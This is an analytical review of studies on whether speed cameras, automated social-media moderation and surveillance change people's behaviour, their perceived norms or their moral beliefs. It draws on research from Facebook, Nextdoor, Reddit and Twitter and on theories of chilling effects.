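Among men, the fall in deterred drivers almost matches the rise in manipulators. Corbett and Caramlau think that drivers were cautious while cameras were new and later learned to brake and accelerate around them. The rise in female conformers could more easily reflect internalization. However, the two samples came from different places and were chosen in different ways, and nobody followed the same drivers over time. Corbett and Caramlau doubt that sampling could explain so large a shift.

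In *Costing lives or saving lives*, Mountain, Hirst and Maher similarly judged in 2004 that the spread of cameras had raised the perceived risk of prosecution but had not fundamentally changed attitudes to the consequences of excessive speed. A later report by Allsop for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, predicted that speeds would rise if the cameras were removed. By that prediction, drivers would fail the removal test, at least in their behaviour.

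Manipulators also affect what other drivers believe. According to the RAC Foundation's *Four in five people doubt speed camera effectiveness* (2018), 83 per cent of people in a British survey doubted that cameras work because they thought drivers slowed down only while passing one. A driver who brakes at a camera and then speeds off shows their motives far more plainly than one who keeps to the limit throughout. Fixed cameras may therefore lead people to think that hardly anyone accepts the limit, even on roads where many do.

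### The suspicion that cameras are there to make money

In the RAC Foundation's survey, 57 per cent of adults saw cameras as a way of raising revenue. Someone who thinks this can view a speeding ticket as a kind of tax rather than a sign of disapproval.

Many drivers already suspected in the 1990s, when the fines went to the Treasury, that the cameras were there to raise money. Corbett and Caramlau report that drivers voiced this suspicion more after 2000, when a new scheme let part of the money pay for more cameras. According to Allsop, each £60 penalty in 2006–7 left a surplus of only £4 after the camera's operating costs. But this may not reassure a driver who thinks a camera must catch people to cover its costs.

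*Is There Value in Show and Tell?* (Truelove, Stefanidis and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) reports on focus groups in which Australian drivers found visible cameras more acceptable than hidden ones because they thought the visible ones were meant for safety rather than revenue. They also thought hidden cameras were the better deterrent, since a driver might be caught anywhere. An authority may therefore have to choose between deterring drivers more and convincing them that its cameras are there for safety.

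It is hard to tell whether the belief that speed cameras exist to raise money stops drivers from coming to see speeding as wrong, or only gives an excuse to drivers who would never have changed their minds. A driver who resents a fine has an obvious motive for deciding that the government only wanted the money. None of these studies tested whether people who held this belief before their first fine were less likely to change their minds about speeding.

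### What else was changing

Other influences on drivers coincided with the cameras, and Corbett and Simon had no matched roads without cameras for comparison. In Surrey, the council publicised its planned camera sites in the local press, a second camera began operating on the same route, and national campaigns against speeding continued. These influences could partly explain both the greater fear of being caught and the drop in speed.

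The campaign surveys show how hard it is to separate the influences. After a strong campaign about mobile cameras in Northumbria, the share of drivers who thought they were very likely to be caught rose from 54 to 60 per cent. A weaker campaign in the West Midlands barely changed that share. Yet more than a third of drivers in both areas said they had slowed down since the first questionnaire, and those who had slowed were no more likely than others to have noticed the publicity. Corbett and Simon suggest that in Surrey their own survey may have made people more alert to cameras, and something similar could have happened here.

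The fall in British road deaths is poor evidence that drivers came to disapprove of speeding. Deaths in 1996 were about 36 per cent below their average for 1981 to 1985, but Corbett and Simon note that safer vehicles and better emergency care may explain more of this fall than better driving.

Comparing people who see many cameras with people who see few does not solve the problem either. Freeman, Kaye and colleagues (2017) surveyed 536 motorists in Queensland for *Is there an observational effect?* and found that those who reported seeing more cameras also reported more speeding. People who speed have more reason to look out for cameras, so this correlation does not show that cameras cause speeding.

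### Moral agreement with the speed limit

*How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy* (Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports an Australian survey that asked 1,168 drivers about the morality of the speeding law itself. About 71 per cent of those who answered agreed that people should obey the law because it is the right thing to do, but 54 per cent agreed that it represents "the moral values of people like me". The second statement refers to a group, so it mixes personal moral belief with a perceived norm.

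Drivers rated visible cameras as fairer than hidden ones (2.78 against 2.50 on a four-point scale) and much more effective (4.50 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale). Neither rating predicted how often they sped once the researchers had accounted for their other answers. Agreement with the two statements about the law did predict less speeding, both slightly over the limit and by 10 km/h or more. If this relationship is causal, authorities would reduce speeding more by persuading people that the limit is right than by making cameras seem fairer. But the survey measured attitudes and speeding at the same time, and people who speed may play down the moral importance of obeying the law to excuse themselves.

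About 61 per cent of the drivers had used technology that reveals where cameras are, such as the navigation app Waze. These drivers sped more often than non-users and agreed less with both moral statements. They had also noticed more hidden cameras in the previous two weeks (1.9 on average, against 1.1), so the apps may let drivers treat a hidden camera much as manipulators treat a visible one. The survey can't show whether using an app weakens moral agreement or whether people who already disagree with the law are keener to install one.

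*Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, combined focus groups with a survey of more than 16,000 drivers in the United States. Only 21 per cent fell into a group that saw safe driving as part of being a good person. Another 14 per cent avoided speeding because they thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 26 per cent thought that rules matter but so does context. Of all drivers, 49 per cent said it was safer for them to keep up with traffic than to obey the limit. Yet nearly three in four supported automated enforcement where speed-related crashes were likely, so support for cameras is again a poor guide to how people feel about their own speeding.

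Many of these drivers thought that speeding began only where enforcement did, typically 10 to 12 mph above the limit. Corbett and Simon had found much the same in Britain, where cameras were set to photograph drivers only when they exceeded the limit by some margin. They argued that this margin encouraged people to think 40 mph in a 30 mph zone was legal enough, and recommended reducing it. Enforcement may well have influenced people's idea of right conduct here, though in an unhelpful direction. It can't be the whole explanation, because drivers were setting their own limits before cameras existed.

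### Cameras that look for phones

Several Australian states now use cameras to detect drivers holding phones. These are the traffic devices closest to AI moderation, because they have to recognise what a person is doing and not just measure a speed. There is little evidence on how they affect drivers' beliefs. In Truelove and colleagues' focus groups with 58 drivers, participants said that seeing a camera would not in itself convince them that using a phone was risky, and that a fine would change their behaviour only briefly. They wanted campaigns to explain the danger.

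Some drivers said that people who knew about the cameras would put their phone in the glovebox or boot before setting off. Others expected people to hold it where the camera couldn't see. Someone could do either without changing their mind about whether using a phone at the wheel is wrong, and holding it out of view might make using it more dangerous.

Truelove and colleagues also gave 1,168 drivers, apparently the same people as in the 2026 paper, descriptions of roads with different kinds of camera. Combining visible and hidden cameras worked best overall at making drivers less willing to use a phone and more accepting of the technology. However, the drivers were responding to imaginary journeys, and fear alone can make people less willing to break a rule.

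## What happens after automated moderation on social platforms

Social platforms record what people post before and after a filter acts, so they offer much better evidence about behaviour than speed camera studies, which often rely on drivers to report how fast they go. These records don't show what users privately believe, and researchers have rarely asked them.

### How a filter decides

Automated moderation usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform chooses a threshold and acts on anything that scores above it. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, built a classifier that predicts whether its community moderators would vote to remove a comment.

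In 2022, Facebook's system for threats and incitement to violence had two thresholds. Facebook hid comments that scored above the lower one unless readers changed a setting to show all comments, and it sent the commenters no warning. It deleted comments that scored above the higher one and warned the people who had written them. Other readers saw no sign that a deleted comment had existed.

A classifier's score measures how likely a violation is, not how serious it would be. A cruel remark in unusual words may score lower than a joke worded like a threat. Classifiers can also struggle with context and dialect. A user whose post is deleted may therefore learn that a phrase can get a post removed, but not what is wrong with the phrase.

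### Comments on either side of a threshold

People who write threats differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing users whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would reveal little about the effects of deletion. A threshold allows a fairer comparison. If Facebook deletes comments that score above 0.90, a comment at 0.901 is almost the same as one at 0.899, and the people who wrote them are also almost the same on average. Any sharp difference in what happens next is probably due to the deletion.

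In practice the cut-off is not perfectly sharp. Users report some comments that score below it, and other systems spare some that score above it. Researchers correct for this by dividing one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour at the threshold) / (jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold)

Suppose Facebook deletes 20 per cent of comments just below the threshold and 70 per cent of those just above it. Users whose comments fall just below go on to break the rules 0.30 times on average, and users whose comments fall just above do so 0.25 times. Dividing the difference in violations by the difference in deletion rates gives the effect of a deletion, which is −0.05/0.50, or 0.10 fewer violations on average.

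Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this method to 412 million comments that 1.3 million American users posted in the summer of 2022. They counted a violation whenever Facebook later hid or deleted a comment. The table shows their estimates for threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time of deletion, and for authors with no recent violations.

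| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Author's violations over the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Author's comments over the next 7 days | 13.0 | −4.6 |

Some of the fall in violations occurred because people wrote less. But in the short threads, the rate of violations also fell, from about 5.4 to 3.8 per hundred comments. People who had received a warning gradually went back to commenting as much as before, and over 28 days they still had about 0.19 fewer violations. That total is cumulative, though, and the estimate for 21 days was already 0.20. Most of the improvement may therefore have come in the first three weeks, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

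Deletion also affected other people in the short threads. Later violations still fell by 0.88 when the original author's comments were excluded. This is odd, because the other participants received no notice, and if the comment had scored slightly lower, Facebook would usually have hidden it from them anyway. Perhaps the warned author stopped replying and a quarrel died down, or perhaps some readers had chosen to see all comments and would have answered the threat. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that deletion stopped conversations from derailing, which could happen without anyone changing their view of threats or of what other users consider normal. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads.

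Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone, whether the author or others in the thread.

All of these results concern behaviour, as measured by Facebook's own systems. A user who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same in these data as one who had stopped making threats.

### Seeing less of other people's bad behaviour

Filters might also influence people who never break a rule, by changing what they see. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 members, half of whom had a filter.

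In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment only if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and the classifier gave it a high score. Many people had read the comments before anyone reported them, so the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 per cent. In the next trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. It hid anything that scored 0.70 or more for "toxicity" on Perspective, a free tool from Google. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent, and views of offensive comments by about 70 per cent.

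Neither filter significantly changed how often members visited the site, how much they posted or how much offensive material they wrote. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that the weakness of the 2022 filter can't explain its lack of effect, because a much stronger filter did no better.

A simpler reason why the stronger filter changed so little may be that members rarely saw offensive material even without it. According to the published averages, members without it saw about one offensive post for every 1,700 posts they viewed, and one offensive comment for every 400 or so comments. Hiding nearly all of this material may hardly change members' impression of how their neighbours behave.

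Members also wrote very few offensive comments, about 0.002 each on average in the published figures for the later trial. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that their trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations, which for offensive comments is about 0.001 per member, or half the average. The filter could therefore have reduced offensive comments by a quarter without the trial detecting it.

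The trials also do not show how silent hiding affects the person whose post is hidden, because Nextdoor randomised readers, not writers. Nextdoor hid insults from members with the filter whether or not the writer had the filter. Only the Facebook study measured the effect of hiding on writers. Grüning and Katsaros recorded behaviour, not attitudes, and they note that filtering might have changed how members saw their neighbours.

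### Does the notice explain the difference?

Grüning and Katsaros think the most straightforward reason deletion worked on Facebook and hiding didn't is that Facebook told people when it deleted their comments. This is plausible, because someone who doesn't know their comment is hidden has nothing to react to, except perhaps a lack of replies.

But deletion differed from hiding in other ways. The warning threatened to restrict the commenter's account, and repeat offenders could not post for 24 hours. Anyone who changed a setting could still read a hidden comment, but not a deleted one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also compared hiding with leaving a comment alone, but compared deletion with hiding. Deletion applied to comments that the classifier rated more likely to break the rules, so the people who wrote them may have found it easier to see what they had done wrong.

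Some evidence suggests that a message can work without a penalty. Grüning and Katsaros describe a large trial in which Twitter asked people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them. People sent fewer of these replies and wrote fewer offensive tweets later. In the Valencia experiment, though, messages without punishment soon lost their effect.

Even if the notice caused the difference, it could have worked in several ways. Facebook warned users that their comment violated its policy and that they might face restrictions if they did it again. One user might learn what the policy prohibits, another that Facebook disapproves of threats, and a third that they could lose their account if they make another threat. All three would probably write fewer threats, but the third would have changed only their compliance.

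Researchers could test whether notifying users matters by notifying only some users whose comments a platform hides. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to notify users whose posts they remove or demote, which should make hiding posts without notice less common there.

### Bots and human moderators on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where both bots and people remove posts and often leave a public message explaining why. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million moderation events of this kind from 2021 to 2025. They classed a moderator as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto", and as a team account if it contained "modteam". They assumed the remaining accounts belonged to individual people.

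To measure withdrawal, which they call self-censorship, the researchers compared how often a user posted before and after the removal:

x = log(posts after / (posts before + 1))

The added 1 stands for the removed post. They then turned x into a probability that the user had withdrawn:

P(withdrawn) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846)))

Take a user with nine earlier posts, or ten including the removed one. If the user posts ten times afterwards, the probability is 0.07. With five posts it is 0.16, and with one post it is 0.66. The researchers also estimated a probability of "resistance", which is high when moderators keep removing an unusually large share of the user's later posts. Their measure of compliance combines the two:

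P(compliant) = (1 − P(withdrawn)) × (1 − P(resistant))

After a removal by a bot, the average probability of withdrawal was 0.072 lower than after a removal by an individual moderator, and 0.085 lower than after one by a team account. Compliance was higher by 0.045 and 0.078, respectively. Resistance differed very little, and the typical user in every group had no further removals. The higher compliance after bot removals therefore largely reflects the lower withdrawal. Users were more likely to keep posting after a bot removed something, but there is little sign that bots were better at stopping them from breaking rules.

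Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take it less personally when a bot removes their content, because the bot seems to apply a rule without judging them. If that is right, bots may keep people in the conversation but convey less disapproval. The study can't test this because it did not measure perceived norms or moral beliefs.

Posts were not randomly assigned to bots or people, and the two handled very different violations. Where the researchers could identify a reason, about six in ten bot removals concerned the user's account, which might be too new, unverified or short of "karma" (points earned from other users' votes). Fewer than one in five removals by individual or team accounts had such a reason. A user whose account is too new has no cause for shame and can wait and post again.

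The bots' advantage appeared within every category of violation and was largest for harmful or illegal content, so the mix of categories can't fully explain it. Even within a category, though, forums may use bots for clear cases, such as a banned word, and leave disputed cases to people. Sorting moderators by username will also have misclassified some accounts.

Users tended to resist less after messages that explained causes, but more after longer messages. Moderators may simply write longer messages to people who are already causing trouble.

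### Randomly reporting hateful tweets

*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) describes a Twitter experiment that avoided comparing unequal cases by choosing at random which tweets to report. The sample was 6,000 tweets by different users, nearly all containing slurs about disability. Jiménez-Durán reported half of them to Twitter for breaking its rules on hateful conduct. Over the next three weeks, users whose tweets he had reported were as active as the others, and the hateful share of their tweets was only 1.8 per cent lower, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that moderating content does not necessarily moderate users.

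This seems to contradict the Facebook result, but it is a weak test of removal. Reporting a tweet raised the chance that Twitter would remove it by only 1.4 percentage points, from roughly 2 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or about 42 extra removals among the 3,000 reported authors. If all 42 had stopped posting hateful tweets, the group's average would have fallen by only about 1.4 per cent.

Twitter also punished some people in ways outsiders couldn't see, such as temporarily locking their accounts. It told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by a further 6.6 per cent of the reported accounts, though it didn't always send such updates. Most reported authors may still have faced no sanction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of reporting than about what happens to people whose posts a platform removes.

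The reports did lead people who had received the tweets as replies to spend about 10 per cent more time on Twitter. Moderation might therefore change how a platform looks to its users by changing who stays, even if the people who post hateful tweets don't change their behaviour.

### What users think is normal

People can badly misjudge what is normal on a platform. Jiménez-Durán also surveyed 3,000 American Twitter users and paid them for accurate guesses about the share of tweets that were hateful. The median guess was 33 per cent, while the measured figure was below 1 per cent. This mistaken descriptive norm persisted even though Twitter already removed some hateful tweets. Users may remember the few hateful tweets they see, or hear about them elsewhere.

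Removing bad examples can change behaviour when they make up a large part of what people see. In *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) showed 180 German-speaking online workers a forum they had built for the experiment, with discussions of topics such as refugees and feminism. Some participants saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments in each discussion. Others saw only the friendly and neutral ones, without being told that anything was missing. A third group saw hostile comments with replies from users who objected to them.

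Three raters scored each participant's own comments from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). Silently removing the hostile examples lowered the average score by 0.39 points. It also cut the number of clearly hostile comments (7 or higher) from 24 to 4, but only 11 people wrote those 24 comments, so the exact size of that drop is unreliable. Objections from other users had no significant effect, perhaps because they drew attention to how common the hostility was, or because they were rather hostile themselves.

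Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter infer that participants had learned a descriptive norm. This is reasonable, but they measured only what participants wrote, not what participants thought others did or approved of. Some participants may just have copied the tone of the comments above theirs. The result is easier to reconcile with the Nextdoor trials than it first seems, because a third of the comments in the unfiltered forum were hostile, whereas offensive material on Nextdoor was extremely rare.

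In *Breaking the Silence*, Sasse and Grossklags (2023) asked about perceived norms. Their 839 German-speaking participants imagined joining their town's Facebook group and read posts by women that had attracted sexist replies. The moderators had either left the replies up or replaced them with a deletion notice. They had also publicly reprimanded the men who wrote the replies, contacted them privately or done neither.

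Participants rated sexism in the group as less common when moderators had deleted the replies (2.06 on a scale from 0 to 5) than when they had left them up (3.37). Deletion also made sexism seem less accepted. When the replies stayed up, a reprimand, especially a public one, made sexism seem much less accepted but no less common. A public reprimand for a deleted reply made sexism seem more common than deletion alone did, presumably because readers learned from it what the moderators had deleted.

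Moderation in this experiment therefore changed both descriptive and injunctive perceived norms. Deleting the offending reply had a drawback, because participants thought a reprimand was fairer when they could still read the reply. Sasse and Grossklags suggest that people want to judge the offence for themselves. Participants completed a questionnaire about their own sexist attitudes only before they saw the group, so the study can't show whether moderation changed those attitudes. The moderators were also apparently human, and the notices named a "moderation team". An automated filter that hides replies without a notice should still make sexism look rarer, but it gives readers no evidence that anyone disapproves.

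A platform can also state its rules before anyone breaks them. In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, Matias (2019) randomly added an announcement of the rules to some of 2,190 discussions in a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers. Newcomers' compliance rose by about 8 percentage points. Discussions with the announcement were also 70 per cent more likely to attract comments from new users, according to a later review, *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*.

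The experiment is based on the theory that announcing rules changes what people think is normal in a forum, and that newcomers have the most to learn about this. But Matias measured people's behavior, not their perceived norms or private attitudes. Such announcements also mention that moderators enforce the rules, so some newcomers may have complied to avoid having their comments removed.

### After Meta loosened its rules

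In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, relaxed its speech rules and cut back its automatic searches for violations, relying more on user reports. The changes covered violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been "over-enforcing" its rules and limiting legitimate political debate.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter moderation, collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and the six months after Meta changed its speech rules. *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026) reports that the abuse CCDH found targeted both Republicans and Democrats. According to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, abusive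 comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000 and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600.

This resembles a removal test on a very large scale. The obvious explanation is lost deterrence, meaning that many people had held back only because Facebook would have deleted their threats. If so, they had complied without internalizing the rule, and once they expected no penalty, they wrote what they had already wanted to write. Neither their perceived norms nor their moral beliefs had to change.

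A changed norm would produce the same rise. People who saw more abuse under politicians' posts might have concluded that it was common (a descriptive norm). They might also have taken Meta's announcement as a sign that such comments had become more acceptable (an injunctive norm), which would be an expressive effect of relaxing a rule. A few might even have come to think that abusing politicians was justified. Meta changed its rules and its enforcement together, so the timing doesn't help separate these explanations.

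It is also possible that people wrote no more abuse than before and Facebook deleted less of it. Outside researchers can usually collect only comments that are still on Facebook, so they would probably never have counted a threat that Facebook deleted on arrival. An earlier count of antisemitic comments to members of Congress, reported by The Jerusalem Post, fits this explanation quite well. The daily average jumped from 6.5 to nearly 30 after 4 February 2025 and then stayed level until at least early April. Relaxing a filter would likely cause a sudden rise like this, whereas a norm would probably take longer to shift. Meta has rejected the claim that its changes caused a rise in antisemitic content.

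Politics changed in the same months, with a new president taking office in January. Raphael Kahan (2026) reports on the Israeli news site ynet that the researchers pointed to Meta's decision to show people more political content as well as to its looser rules. More readers would mean more comments of every kind, including abusive ones. Threats also rose on X, where Christopher, in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, reports a fivefold increase in threats and wishes of harm against candidates before the American elections of November 2026.

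Whatever caused the rise, abusive comments from both periods together make up only about 1.3 per cent of the 8 million. Most commenters did not write abuse under either set of rules. Their restraint is weak evidence about internalization, because many of them had probably never wanted to threaten anyone.

Meta could distinguish between some of these explanations if it kept records of the comments it deleted. Counting all abusive comments, including the deleted ones, would show whether behaviour had changed at all. If lost deterrence caused the increase, it should be largest among users whom Facebook had previously warned. If users' perception of the norm had changed, abuse should also have spread to people with clean records, particularly after they had seen it in other threads. Researchers would need private survey answers from the same users before and after January 2025 to tell whether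 anyone's moral beliefs had changed.

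## How silence under surveillance changes perceived norms

A platform's records omit the posts that people decided against writing, some of them because of chilling effects. This silence matters for moral norms because people judge what their neighbours think partly from what their neighbours say. If enough people fall silent, a view that many hold can come to look rare.

### Fear of punishment or fear of standing out

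American courts developed the idea of a chilling effect in free speech cases after the Second World War. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court worried that a broad libel law would make critics of officials "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", since even a true statement can be expensive to defend. In 1978, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed this worry into a theory, in which speakers may be sure that a remark is lawful and still fear that a court will get it wrong. A rational speaker therefore weighs the remark against the likelihood and severity of punishment, and sometimes says nothing.

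Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that explaining chilling effects as a calculation of legal risk is poor psychology. People rarely know what the law says and often don't calculate, and he cites a review that found the effects of deterrence on crime "modest to negligible". He argues instead that people who are unsure what they may say, or who is watching, look at what others do and follow it, more to avoid disapproval than prosecution. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), the introduction to Penney's book on the subject, lists four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever is watching.

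Kaminski and Witnov made part of this argument earlier, in *The Conforming Effect* (2015). They drew on social psychology to argue that surveillance makes people conform to what they think the group's norms are, even when they don't realise it. Penney also applies the idea to vague laws, personal threats and online abuse.

If people fear legal harm, we would expect them to say less, but if they are conforming, they should say more of whatever the group considers normal, which could include abuse.

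Penney may dismiss fear too quickly. Drivers slowed for speed cameras largely because they expected to be caught, and he accepts that deterrence could matter more if enforcement became swift, certain and personal, as automated enforcement can be. But the motive for silence affects perceived norms. Someone who keeps quiet to conform already has a belief about other people, which may be false, while someone can keep quiet to avoid a penalty without any such belief.

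### How watching could change a belief

For surveillance to change what people think is right by this route, four things have to happen:

1. People who expect monitoring hold back some of what they would otherwise say.
2. Others see less disagreement as a result.
3. They conclude that fewer people disagree.
4. Some of them adjust their own view to match.

In the proposed sequence, behaviour changes first, as people hold back from speaking. Perceived norms change next, as people conclude that fewer others disagree. Personal moral beliefs change only at the end. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, with different people and topics, so the whole sequence is a conjecture, even where the evidence for a single step is good.

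### Do people hold back?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. Penney studied traffic to Wikipedia articles on topics readers might be nervous about looking up, and found that it fell significantly and immediately after the news broke. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, he writes that the threat of surveillance chilled tens of millions of people, maybe more.

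Penney, who served as an unpaid expert witness when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA, reports that judges persistently treated its claims of a chilling effect as too speculative. In a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the time can also look like effects of the Snowden news. For example, interest in terrorism may have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and then faded on its own. Page views also count visits, not people, so they are a poor basis for judging how many readers stayed away or why.

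A study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker similarly found that Google searches for terms that might get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 4 per cent across 41 countries after the leaks. The number of countries makes an event in any one of them a less likely explanation, though this study is also a before-and-after comparison.

An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) provides better evidence of causation. Participants saw terms of agreement reminding them that their online activity could be monitored, then answered questions about expressing political opinions on Facebook. The reminder made those who believed their opinions were outside the mainstream less willing to express them. This fits Penney's account, because unpopular opinions were no more illegal than popular ones. A defender of Schauer could reply that people with unpopular opinions have more reason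 to expect trouble from the authorities.

In *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 390 American social media users about six topics, including politics, health and religion, and interviewed 20 of them. A one-unit rise in their measure of perceived support, based on the share of a user's connections who seemed to agree, was associated with about a third lower odds of staying silent, and a one-unit rise in audience size with about a fifth higher odds. Among people who posted, those who perceived less support reported a larger gap between what they said and what they believed. One interviewee had posted strong support for Black Lives Matter because his circle expected it, although he had no strong opinion himself, which Penney's theory predicts and Schauer's does not.

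These are correlations in self-reported behaviour, and most of the pressure came from friends, colleagues and strangers, not from an authority. People who have stopped talking to others may also decide, for that reason, that those others disagree with them. But the study suggests that perceived norms influence who speaks, so silence could lead to more silence. Reddit users who withdraw after a removal would add to it.

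### A model of who speaks

The sequence begins with a choice. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models this choice for people under an authority, such as a government or a platform. The people in the model decide by calculation, so it is closer to Schauer's account than to Penney's.

Each person wants to express a level of dissent d, between 0 and 1, and chooses to express a level a that is no higher than d. Boldness, b, is how much the person values speaking as they wish. The authority sets how much dissent it tolerates (t), how severely it punishes (s) and how closely it watches (v). More outspoken dissent is easier to notice, so the chance that the authority notices dissent at level a is v + (1 − v)a. It punishes any dissent it notices above t.

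If every offence carries the same punishment, a person who wants to go beyond t has two options worth considering: say everything, or retreat to t. Saying everything pays if

b(d − t) > s[v + (1 − v)d]

The left side is what the person gains by speaking fully, and the right side is the expected punishment.

Suppose a forum tolerates dissent up to t = 0.2 and punishes anything beyond that with severity s = 1.5. A member wants to dissent at 0.6 and values each unit of dissent she expresses at b = 3, so speaking fully instead of stopping at 0.2 gains her 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. With surveillance at 0.2, her chance of being noticed is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The expected punishment is 1.5 × 0.68 = 1.02, which is less than her gain, so she speaks. If better software raises surveillance to 0.8, the chance rises to 0.92 and the expected punishment to 1.38. This exceeds her gain, so she limits her dissent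 to 0.2, although her opinion has not changed.

The table adds three other members who are equally bold.

| Dissent the member wants to express | Expressed when surveillance is 0.2 | Expressed when surveillance is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Three of the four people want to go further than the forum allows. A reader sees two of them do so under weak surveillance but only the most extreme one under strong surveillance. Dissent therefore looks rarer and more fringe than it is.

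The pattern changes if the punishment grows with the offence. Small breaches then draw little punishment, so mild dissenters speak freely while strong ones tone themselves down. If these members had a boldness of only 1, none would go beyond about 0.39 with surveillance at 0.2, or about 0.27 with surveillance at 0.5. At either level, a reader would still see three dissenters, but all three would seem milder than they were, especially at 0.5. With surveillance at 0.8, all three would fall back to the tolerated level.

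The authority in the model wants little dissent but also wants to avoid punishing people. It can always achieve both by tolerating nothing, watching everything and threatening a punishment so severe that nobody speaks. In one simulation with 100,000 people, an authority that changed its policy by trial and error first became more tolerant to avoid punishing nearly everyone. It then tightened its rules step by step as people gave way. Bold populations could delay this tightening for a long time, and some authorities facing them settled on tolerating almost everything.

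A forum that reached the severe policy would have no dissent and no punishments, so a newcomer could easily think everyone agreed. The members' opinions would not have changed, because Daymude and colleagues hold desired dissent fixed and people in the main model don't learn from one another. The model explains why people stay silent, but it doesn't address how silence affects beliefs.

### What other people make of the silence

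When a reader decides against opening a Wikipedia article about terrorism, nobody else notices, so the Wikipedia and Google findings can't show that people came to see less disagreement. Withholding speech can change other people's perception of the norm in this way only if they would have heard the speech. Even then, their perception may not match what is visible. Twitter users, for example, vastly overestimated how many tweets were hateful.

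The sequence also requires people to be aware of the monitoring when they write but forget about it when they read, which is a tension. Compliance under strict enforcement is weak evidence of sincerity, so a reader who remembered the monitoring would conclude little from a quiet forum. One of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed said that if someone was moderating their opinion, "I wouldn't really know it", and that she took posts at face value. When a filter is silent, readers may not know that they need to allow for it.

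If people do take silence for agreement, the likely result is pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 70 of 100 employees object to a new rule at work but stay quiet because the company monitors its message board. Each objector knows they are silent out of caution but assumes the other 69 are silent because they agree. The perceived norm has changed even though nobody's moral beliefs have. This can last indefinitely, because every objector who stays quiet gives the others another reason to think they are alone.

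This also complicates the removal test. If the company stopped monitoring the board, the objectors might stay quiet because each still believed that the others supported the rule. An observer could mistake their silence for sincere support. Announcing the results of an anonymous poll might lead them to object within a day, much as Britain's lockdown announcement corrected people's beliefs about how many others supported distancing.

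### From what is common to what is right

In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning that an act is common or rare changes what people think of it. American online participants read short stories about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test and stealing a colleague's lunch, and rated each act on 100-point scales. After answering some trivia questions, they read each story again, this time with either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the people in it doing the same thing, and rated the act again.

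The table combines results from five studies with about 2,270 people. It gives the average change, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings vary.

| What participants rated | Told that 80% do it | Told that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| How far others approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
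| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

When participants learned that an act was common, they readily inferred that other people approved of it, so the perceived injunctive norm changed a lot. Their own moral judgements hardly changed between the ratings they gave before and after learning this, although earlier work by Björn Lindström and others had found that people judge both selfish and generous acts as more moral when they are common.

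Silence makes dissent look uncommon, so the 20 per cent version is the closer match. Its effect on perceived approval was weaker, but it produced the only significant shift in personal moral belief. That shift was tiny, equal to 2 points out of 100 if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points. The figure may understate what happens when a familiar opinion disappears, because many participants probably already thought these acts were rare. Those who had thought an act was common lowered their own moral rating of it more when they learned that it wasn't. The figure may also overstate the effect, because participants were given the percentages as facts, whereas people under surveillance have to guess them from silence that they have some reason to distrust.

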